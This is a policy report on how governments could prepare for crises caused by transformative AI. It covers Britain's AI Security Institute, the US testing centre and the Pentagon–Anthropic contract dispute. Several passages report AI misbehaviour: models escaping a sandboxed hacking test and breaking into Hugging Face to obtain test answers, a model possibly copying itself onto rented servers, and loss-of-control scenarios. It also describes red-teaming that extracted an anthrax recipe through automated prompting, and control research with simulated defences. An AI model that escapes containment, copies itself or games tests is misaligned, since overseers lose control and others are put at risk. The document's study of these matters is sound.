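# Government readiness for transformative AI: what it requires and how to measure it

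## What government readiness for transformative AI means

Government readiness for transformative AI is a government's ability to act in time if artificial intelligence changes society as deeply as industrialisation did and brings crises with it. Work on AI readiness draws on emergency planning and political science. Emergency planners have long prepared for events whose date and form nobody can know in advance, such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, and political scientists have tried to measure what states can do.

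Private companies build the most capable AI systems, unlike the first nuclear weapons, which government laboratories built. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States houses about three quarters of the world's compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and that companies own almost 94 percent of that American share. Most of the people with deep technical knowledge of the systems also work for companies, so a government that wants to step in during an emergency starts without most of the hardware and expertise.

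### Transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" while explaining why a grant-making foundation meant to spend money on AI risk. Karnofsky applied it to AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that wording leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that can be met in any of three ways. AI systems could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives the transition. They could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition directly.

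All three concern effects on the world, and none requires a machine to resemble a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, usually means a system that can perform any intellectual task a person can. A system that surpasses people in only a few fields could still be transformative if those fields matter enough, so a government that waited for a machine to match people at everything might wait too long.

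Readers have often taken "transformative AI" to mean something smaller. Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Karnofsky wrote, later published a clarification because most people who encountered the definition confused it with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". Its chart of six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history shows a far larger change after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. By that standard, many striking uses of AI are not transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which considers several levels of transformation, puts the kind of mass surveillance already possible at the time well below Karnofsky's threshold.

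Economists have since added a condition about speed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) credits the definition to Karnofsky but describes a transition "occurring over a much shorter time period" than the earlier revolutions. Karnofsky's short definition does not include speed, though he did think the change might come quickly. The added condition may matter more to governments than the rest of the definition, because states had generations to build the offices that dealt with factories and railways.

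### State capacity, and what readiness adds to it

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) defined governance as the ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, regardless of whether the government is democratic or its goals are good. In his account, capacity consists of resources and the professional training of officials. He also considered autonomy, the freedom officials have from detailed instructions. Too little autonomy makes officials slow, but with too much they start to set their own goals. He argued that better-trained officials should have more autonomy.

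Two of his observations also apply to AI. First, capacity varies within a single state. Brazil has what researchers call "islands of excellence", agencies far better than the rest of the government, which a national average hides. A country can likewise have an excellent central bank but no public employees who can interpret an AI model's behaviour. Second, a state may be able to do more than it currently does. During the two world wars the United States raised far more in taxes than it does in peacetime, so its peacetime tax revenue understates what the state could do if it had to.

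A government has time to draw on such reserves in a war that lasts years but not in a crisis that lasts days. Readiness is therefore only the part of state capacity that is in place before a crisis and usable in the time the crisis allows. It consists of response capabilities, each a specific thing a government can do, such as ordering a data centre to stop a computation.

Having a plan, having resources and being able to act in time are different things, as the United States showed in 2025. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July, which CNAS judged an ambitious foundation but still a high-level blueprint, with open questions about implementation and legal authority. The government also had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its main office for testing advanced models, but CAISI had access to new models before release only when companies volunteered them. The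 government's ability to act in time depended partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that was one of its strongest tools for getting information from industry. Most of the Act's provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025, and a month later Congress had not renewed them. An emergency plan that relied on those provisions would have been unchanged on paper, but the government would have lost the legal authority to carry it out.

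### One crisis, five requirements

In a hypothetical crisis, a company that rents out servers finds on a Friday evening that a customer has rented several thousand AI chips under a false name. The chips are running a copy of an unreleased model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Nobody at the developer approved the copy, and it is unclear whether a thief put it there or the model copied itself.

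Whether the government notices a problem depends on compute visibility, its knowledge of where large amounts of compute are, who uses them and for what. Without that knowledge, officials rely on someone telling them, and that person may not be the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment with no internet access. According to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI appears to have learned of this only about a week later, when Hugging Face described the break-in publicly. Government experts had no established channel for assessing models that a company uses only internally.

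Next, someone has to understand what is running on the servers, including whether the model can get into other machines and whether switching it off in one place would stop it. This takes technical staff whom senior officials trust. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how this step fails: a junior official warns that a model has become very good at AI research, and a superior who lacks the background to see the danger dismisses the warning.

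If the government lacks such people, it must find them outside, so it also needs fast procurement. An agency that opens a tender on Saturday will not have a contract by Sunday. A government team may also need to agree special access to commercial AI services beforehand, because their safety controls could block its work. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, reports that this happened to Hugging Face's security team with the services it tried while investigating the July break-in, and the team used a Chinese model instead.

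Then somebody must order the shutdown. The server company may agree to turn off the machines when asked, or it may refuse because other customers share them or because its lawyers fear a claim for damages. If it refuses, officials need emergency powers, meaning legal authority to act at once beyond what ordinary law allows, and they need to know which of them may use those powers.

The fifth requirement, incident response, determines how fast a government can do all this. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Responding to one takes a lead agency, working telephone numbers and people who have practised together. For the first 48 hours of a hypothetical emergency, Wasil and colleagues list three tasks: halt further development of the model, secure its weights, and bring AI and security experts into one room. Weights are the numbers that make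 up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can run it. Nobody can recall them once they have spread. Even a legally sound order to close an account at one server company will not stop a model that was copied to another company the day before.

The five can partly substitute for one another, except that none of the others can make up for failing to notice a problem. For example, good staff reduce the need to buy help, and a cooperative company makes a legal order unnecessary.

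### Where the list comes from

The 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it set much of the pattern for later work. They worked through three scenarios for the US federal government: a company suffers a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system; a foreign state steals a model's weights; and users defeat a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. They divided preparedness into detection, escalation to senior officials, and response. They argued for this approach on the grounds that a government can prepare without settling how likely each threat is.

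Parts of it dated quickly. For detection, it relied partly on reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order required from companies, including the locations of large computing clusters, but President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. In its first scenario, the company's safety team fears that the model may soon hack its way out of a secure research space, and that detail has not dated.

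CNAS wrote its November 2025 list of three capacities for a different administration, one wary of regulation. Situational awareness is the ability to detect and understand new AI capabilities and risks. Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when they no longer fit. Incident response is the ability to contain an incident and learn from it. Policy agility has no real counterpart in the earlier paper, and it works over months rather than hours.

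| Requirement | Wasil and colleagues | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Trained hotline staff; more expertise across agencies | CAISI as lead agency, with $59.2 million a year |
| Procurement speed | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Compute visibility | Future work on what officials must know, such as data-centre locations | No recommendation; better information about models instead |
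| Incident response | Plans with triggers, drills, clear agency roles | Updated playbooks, joint exercises, reviews after incidents |
| Emergency powers | Authority in place beforehand; no statute named | A plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing; no recommendation on shutdown orders |

Neither set of recommendations includes procurement speed, but CNAS's description of AI risk as "a public problem in private hands" is a reason to add it. If companies hold the expertise, a government's readiness depends on how quickly it can obtain some of it. Procurement should be treated separately from staffing because different offices and laws govern buying and hiring, and a government can be good at one and very bad at the other.

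The five requirements also leave out coordination with other countries, which both lists include, and protecting model weights from theft, on which Wasil and colleagues put great weight. Protecting weights is mostly prevention and mostly a job for companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, leans further towards prevention. It wants the government to share security expertise with developers, promote transparency and help write guidance on good practice. It also considers the Department of Homeland Security the natural agency to lead preparations for emergencies.

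### Adopting AI and surviving its crises

"AI readiness" more often means how well a government can use AI in its own public services, which is what the best-known international rankings of government AI readiness measure. Both this and readiness for transformative AI require technical staff and quick purchasing, but using a chatbot well in a tax office doesn't help a government find an uncontrolled model running on rented servers.

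A third usage concerns national strength. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines preparedness as a combination of strategic awareness in government, a strong position in the AI industry, and robust policy strategies. On that view, Europe's 5 percent share of the world's AI computing infrastructure and its high electricity prices count against it. These are serious weaknesses in an economic contest, but they have little bearing on whether a European government could shut down a data centre on its own soil at short notice. From here on, this report uses "readiness" to mean readiness for crises that AI drives.

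### Four kinds of measure

Readiness is harder to measure than to define, and not only for AI. RAND's *Ready for Strategic Readiness?* found that the US Defense Department's definition of strategic readiness did not explain how to measure its dimensions or how they interact. The available evidence on readiness for AI crises falls into four kinds.

Inputs are staff and money. CAISI runs on roughly $10 million a year and Britain's AI Security Institute on about $88 million, according to CNAS's 2026 figures. Budgets are easy to compare, and a gap that wide is probably informative. But Fukuyama cites a poor state in north-eastern Brazil that governed very well on little money, so budgets alone are not enough to judge readiness.

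Documents are laws and plans. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services. Anyone can check that the law exists, but its text does not show whether the officials who receive the reports will understand them.

Performance is what officials manage to do under test conditions. One could give a team the invented crisis above and record how many hours pass before the server company receives a lawful order. This comes closest to readiness as defined here, because time is part of the result. CSET notes that exercises on AI and cyberattacks have already taken place in the United States. However, the designers of an exercise may choose a crisis that the participants can handle.

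Outcomes are the harm avoided, which is what people care about. Fukuyama rejects them as a measure of state quality because they depend on the society around the government as much as on the government. He would instead use capacity to explain outcomes. The July 2026 break-in, for example, did limited damage, so the United States did well on an outcome measure. But Hugging Face itself revoked the stolen credentials and repaired the flaws, and CNAS attributed the limited damage to luck.

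He also criticizes composite indices, which combine many indicators into a single score. The World Bank's governance indicators for 2010 placed China in the 60th percentile for government effectiveness, and he asked what that figure could mean for a state whose local authorities range from excellent to very poor. Such a score can still be tested by comparing it with later outcomes, and how closely they match is its predictive validity. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the best prepared for a pandemic, and COVID-19 provided a test of that ranking within months.

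## Technical staff: the AI Security Institute in Britain and its American counterpart

In the invented crisis, someone in government has to work out what is running on the rented servers, and ministers have to believe that person. Britain has probably gone furthest in hiring people who could do this. In the job advertisement *Chief Research Officer*, its AI Security Institute calls itself the world's largest government technical team working on AI safety and security.

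### Money, pay and hiring rules

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a research body within a ministry and has no regulatory power.

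After Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, his government decided to disband that ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and set up a new department covering business, science and trade. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, enough time for three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to make sure the institute kept its momentum.

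The New York Times puts the government's total backing for the institute at £360 million. DSIT had planned £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. In May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees, with pay of at most £145,000 for everyone except senior leaders. Even if all of them earned that much, salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of a year's budget. Much of the rest presumably pays for computing power and grants. The institute has given outside teams more than £27 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Extra money alone would therefore probably not bring in many more people.

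The British government has already made large exceptions to its pay rules. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers, lists a top salary of £74,605 in base pay plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The post is outside the pay framework for other digital specialists in government. The allowance nearly doubles the salary, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to base pay.

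This is still far less than frontier developers pay. Many employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join, and some call their time there a "tour of duty". The gap has since grown. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, writes that Anthropic's stock-market listing made hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each. The institute has to recruit people who care more about the work than the money, and no allowance a civil service could plausibly pay would change that.

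Hiring quickly required a separate exemption. British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, which takes time, and the researchers the institute wanted were used to starting work within a week of applying. In 2024 the institute raised this problem with the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting pilot of "Class Approvals". The institute could appoint a small number of people without open competition if the type of role and the selection method met conditions agreed beforehand, including technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored these appointments, then allowed the institute to make more of them and offered the approach to other organisations.

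It matters for readiness that officials negotiated the exemption when there was no crisis. The Commission expanded it only after a pilot, regular reporting and some earned trust, and a ministry that asked for a similar exemption during a crisis would have no such record to support its request.

### What the staff test, and on whose terms

Most of the institute's testing concerns cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people's behaviour. Its red team looks for weaknesses in AI models by trying to get past their safeguards. In a session that a New York Times reporter watched, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, but it produced a recipe after the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then the newest ChatGPT model. Staff have found major weaknesses in every leading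 model they have tested, and they report these to the companies, which try to fix them.

Staff also measure what models can do without restrictions. In spring 2026 they found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours.

Loss of control is harder to test. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, explains why in his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*. Where developers agree on a threat and have defences against it, as they do for biological misuse, staff can attack those defences. When the institute began to study how to contain an AI system that works against its operators, no developer had such defences, so one group of researchers built simulated ones and another tried to defeat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started to monitor their models in this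 way.

All of this depends on the companies' consent. Developers let the institute test many models before release, but they do not tell its researchers how they train them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The company voluntarily gave the institute access for safety testing, which no other government body outside the United States received. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

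In a Commons exchange published by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review. Her example is a poor test of the staff, since such images are not among their main subjects, but it does illustrate that they can only tell a company about a fault and the company decides what to do.

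### Departures

Irving came from Google DeepMind and left the institute in 2026 to move back to the San Francisco area for family reasons. He calls it his favourite job to date and remains an adviser. He writes that friction with the rest of government eased over time because good results earned the institute more freedom. After leaving, he co-founded Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that has recruited researchers from the institute's Alignment Team. Resolution has a grant of $160 million, about twice the institute's planned annual budget. It advertises pay well above the norms of universities and nonprofits, so companies are no longer the only employers that can outbid the British government for staff.

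The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also gave up her full-time post. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. She stayed at the institute as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Yarin Gal, a research director, has left as well. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May 2026, and by November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

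Irving and Leung gave personal reasons, and nothing suggests a quarrel. Even so, an organisation of about 100 people replaced much of its leadership within a year, while its parent ministry disappeared and models improved quickly.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though they stressed their uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they added that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would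 be adequate for much more capable systems.

The next day Burnham read from the letter at the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an agreement among the G20 countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

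The government also pointed to £500 million of new money in the Budget, but the Budget came before the letter. The money also has to cover AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's share may be small.

The warning reached the head of government, and he acted on it in public within a day. This is close to the opposite of the failure that Wasil and colleagues feared, in which a superior dismisses a warning he doesn't understand. But other events also influenced him. He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had made possible, had just taken services offline. In the transcript that the MP Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s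 AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister credited the institute along with the companies and other national leaders.

The institute's staff probably influenced how he could make the case more than whether he made it. Without them, he would have had to rely mainly on claims from companies with a commercial interest in the answer. In his response, he also committed the staff to publishing details of international standards before the next G20 meeting and offered their expertise to other governments and to the companies, but he gave them no new legal power to demand a test.

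### The American centre

Most frontier developers are in the United States, but its testing office is much smaller than Britain's. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the office would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing safety testing. The office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

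The American centre's duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. NIST wants these evaluations to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. The centre also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. The British institute is not tasked with opposing other countries' rules.

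The centre's budget is $10 million a year, whereas the Food and Drug Administration, by Kornbluh's figures, spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. NIST does not give the centre's staff numbers, but the budget sets a rough ceiling. If the centre paid everyone the top British rate, about $195,000, and spent nothing on computers or anything else, it could employ about 50 people. Even the $59.2 million that CNAS recommended would leave the centre with less money than the British institute has.

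Comparing the two offices makes the United States look weaker than it is. NIST expects the centre to work with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, which have their own technical staff. Britain also has such staff, for example at its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, but the American agencies are far larger. It is not publicly known how many of the American agencies' staff could examine a frontier model, or whether the centre could call on them over a weekend.

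In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force above the agencies that answers to him and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton leads it, and its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult groups including companies, consumers and religious organisations. The announcement gave the Commerce centre no particular role.

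The task force is due to report around the start of February 2027. Kupor is a member and his office oversees federal hiring, so the task force could propose an American version of the British exemption. So far, it consists of officials who already had full-time jobs, and its creation has not added anyone with the technical skill to analyze a model.

### Skill without access

A government could hire all the technical staff it needs and still lack the evidence it needs. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research.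 Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

The British institute's ordinary work would not have produced this finding. Testing a finished model shows what that model can do, but little about how soon the next one will arrive or how much of the research people still do themselves. To learn that, an evaluator needs the company's internal records, which METR's staff saw. An official with only the published version can read METR's conclusion and has good reason to trust METR, but cannot check how the evidence supports the conclusion or notice something METR missed.

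Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors. That justifies withholding the details from the public, but it would not prevent the company from showing everything to a few officials in confidence. The institute already keeps much of its own research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. There appears to be no public information on whether any government has seen the unredacted assessment.

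Byrne raised the redactions with Burnham at the committee hearing. The Prime Minister replied that he had been talking directly to the developers, including Anthropic, and that even they were worried. Earlier in the session he had suggested that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". This would go further than any of the institute's current arrangements, because the experts could watch a model during development instead of waiting for the company to hand it over.

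Irving's experience is a partial objection to putting so much weight on access. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most useful safety research had to happen inside a company, an assumption he later called "a bad take". Some work does need very large training runs or a full view of a leading model's inner workings, but he came to think that outsiders could do far more than he had supposed. He is talking about research, however, where outsiders can choose problems that suit the models available to them. In an emergency, the government has to understand one particular model, possibly one the company has never released, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

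### Four possible measures

Headcount is easy to publish but also easy to inflate. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at the institute, while the institute claims more than 100 technical staff in its advertisement for a chief research officer. Both figures may be right if the number grew or if one of them included people on loan from elsewhere. An agency can also raise its headcount by hiring beginners or moving existing officials under a new name, without getting better at judging models. As with budgets, a large gap is still informative, since a country with 100 specialists can almost certainly do things that a country with five cannot. A stricter count would include only people who have tested a frontier model themselves in the past year. It would be harder to inflate because each person counted would need a test to match.

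The number of days taken to fill a post is a better measure of speed, but it depends heavily on which dates are used. Irving joined the institute in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024. He spent the time between travelling with his family and working on mathematics, so counting those four months as a hiring delay would be misleading. At one point the institute's job board listed eight jobs, but at least four were invitations to express interest in case a post came up. The time those advertisements stayed open would not show how long the institute took to fill a post.

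Managers can also make the figure look excellent by choosing a candidate before opening the post. The exemption from open competition is sensible, but it makes this easier. A fast hire may be of limited use at first. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, the institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher from California might start work within weeks and still be unable to read an intelligence report on who stole a model. The figure should therefore measure the time until the new employee can do the whole job, including any secret work.

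Staff turnover is the hardest of the four to interpret. The exemptions allow only fixed-term appointments, and people who come for a tour of duty plan to leave, so fairly high turnover is part of the design. Low turnover might even be a bad sign if it meant that no company wanted to hire the staff. Some former employees remain useful to the field. Tom Reed, who tested models before release at the institute, now interviews researchers, including Irving, for the podcast 80,000 Hours. An institute could also easily lower its official figure by giving departing staff part-time titles. Irving and Leung both kept a connection to the institute, so a count of everyone with a role there would miss the loss of two full-time leaders.

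A government needs to know whether a team can still run its tests after the person who designed them has left. The AI Security Institute has published Inspect, its software for evaluating models, and researchers around the world use it, which should help. A government could check this directly by having a team repeat an old test without its original author and comparing the results.

The number of days between a model's completion and the government's first test comes closest to measuring readiness, because it depends on both skill and access. It is also the figure a government is least able to work out alone. The six days for Mythos ran from Anthropic's announcement to the institute's published findings. They show that the staff can write up results quickly, but the model had existed for some time before the announcement, and only Anthropic knows exactly how long. Counting from the announcement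 also leaves out any model a company never announces. A company and a government that both wanted a low number could agree on a brief, shallow test of an early version, so the figure would need a minimum standard for what counts as a test. It would also need a duty on developers to record when they finish training a model, including models they keep for internal use.

Governments can separate the two components by testing models whose weights anyone can download. They need no permission to test these models, and the release date is public, so any delay is their own. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the number of days until the American centre completed its assessment measures the centre's speed. If a government tests such models within days but reaches closed models only after weeks, its problem is access, and hiring more people will not solve it. Downloadable models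 are a poor substitute for closed ones, though. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open model performed about as well on hacking skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that could test only downloadable models would learn about new hacking abilities at least that late.

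## Procurement speed: how the Pentagon bought frontier AI

Buying outside help takes time even when the money is available. In the United States, an agency decides to meet a need with a contract and plans the purchase. It then issues a solicitation, a request for offers that describes what it wants and on what terms. Companies send proposals, officials evaluate them and may negotiate, and the two sides sign a contract.

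The US government usually measures procurement speed by procurement administrative lead time, the number of days from solicitation to signature. *Better Monitoring Could Improve DOD's Management of Award Lead Times* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, covers Pentagon contracts worth more than $250,000. The median lead time for those under $50 million fell from 36 days in 2019 to 29 in 2022, while the median for larger ones rose from 185 days to 255. At the pace Tarassenko described, about two generations of frontier models would appear in the time it took to award one large contract. Delays may have grown since, because the Pentagon made deep cuts to its civilian staff in 2025. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026) warns companies to expect continuing friction.

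The measure leaves out the time before the solicitation, so if two agencies each take a month to choose, one that planned for a year scores the same as one that planned for a week. According to GAO, senior Pentagon officials also don't regularly review the department-wide figures.

### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's AI office avoided most of this process. In June 2025 it gave OpenAI an award of up to $200 million, and on 14 July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI awards of up to $200 million each, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The aim was to develop AI "agents" that carry out tasks in many areas of the department's work. The department could spend far less than these maximum amounts.

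Anthropic describes its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement. Congress created these agreements so that agencies could work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. Most federal purchasing rules do not apply to them, so officials can negotiate terms much as a private buyer would.

The time from award to use is hard to state even for Anthropic, because its model, Claude, was in use before the award. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special government version through other companies' platforms since March 2025. The slow part was security vetting, which took 18 months before Anthropic received its Top Secret clearance. That is nearly twenty times as long as the 2022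 median time to sign a contract of less than $50 million. Comparable dates for the other three suppliers are hard to find in public documents.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss a new use for Claude, putting it on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. By the end of February 2026, more than seven months after the award, they had still not agreed on terms.

### Two limits on use

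The Pentagon wanted a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. Both bans had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, but they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

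The Pentagon objected on principle as well as on practical grounds. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, who now uses the title Secretary of War, said that no supplier should hold a veto over the military. His under secretary, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company to decide. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Joel Thayer, a fellow at a think tank close to the administration, supports the Pentagon's view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business,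 but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems. He also said he might use emergency law to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

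### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, in which he wrote that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials were also discussing with Anthropic how the government could use Mythos.

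The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This case concerned a broader law from 2018, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority held that no bad motive was necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as deliberate subversion and warning that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

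The rulings are compatible on the two laws, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They conflict on the Constitution. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, whereas the appeals judges found that it had acted because the company refused a contract term. The appeals court also held that the need to move quickly allowed the department to hear the company after excluding it instead of before.

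The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, undone three major rulings that favoured the executive.

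Part of the security argument weakened during the litigation. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued that a future version might arrive with hidden changes. This worry is reasonable, and the appeals court shared it, because the military cannot keep using an old version forever. However, the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the worry applies just as much to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Excluding Anthropic also leaves the Pentagon more dependent on those three companies.

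### Four suppliers and six months

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and three others did have equally large agreements with the Pentagon. Yet the Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable threat but still gave its units up to 180 days to remove Claude, presumably because some could not replace it sooner.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These dates show how quickly an agency can turn a tool off, which is easier than replacing it. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. It would have been better to know this beforehand. Companies that had built Claude into products for the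 government faced the same problem, and trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that some members had to re-engineer their products.

The fast legal route was not the only cause of this dependence. Few companies can build a frontier model, so a slower tender would have had to choose among much the same firms. But the quick agreement left the most contentious term unsettled. The department signed in July with Anthropic's limits in place, then demanded their removal a few months later, when Claude was already part of its work. Settling that clause before signing would have taken far less effort than the two lawsuits that followed.

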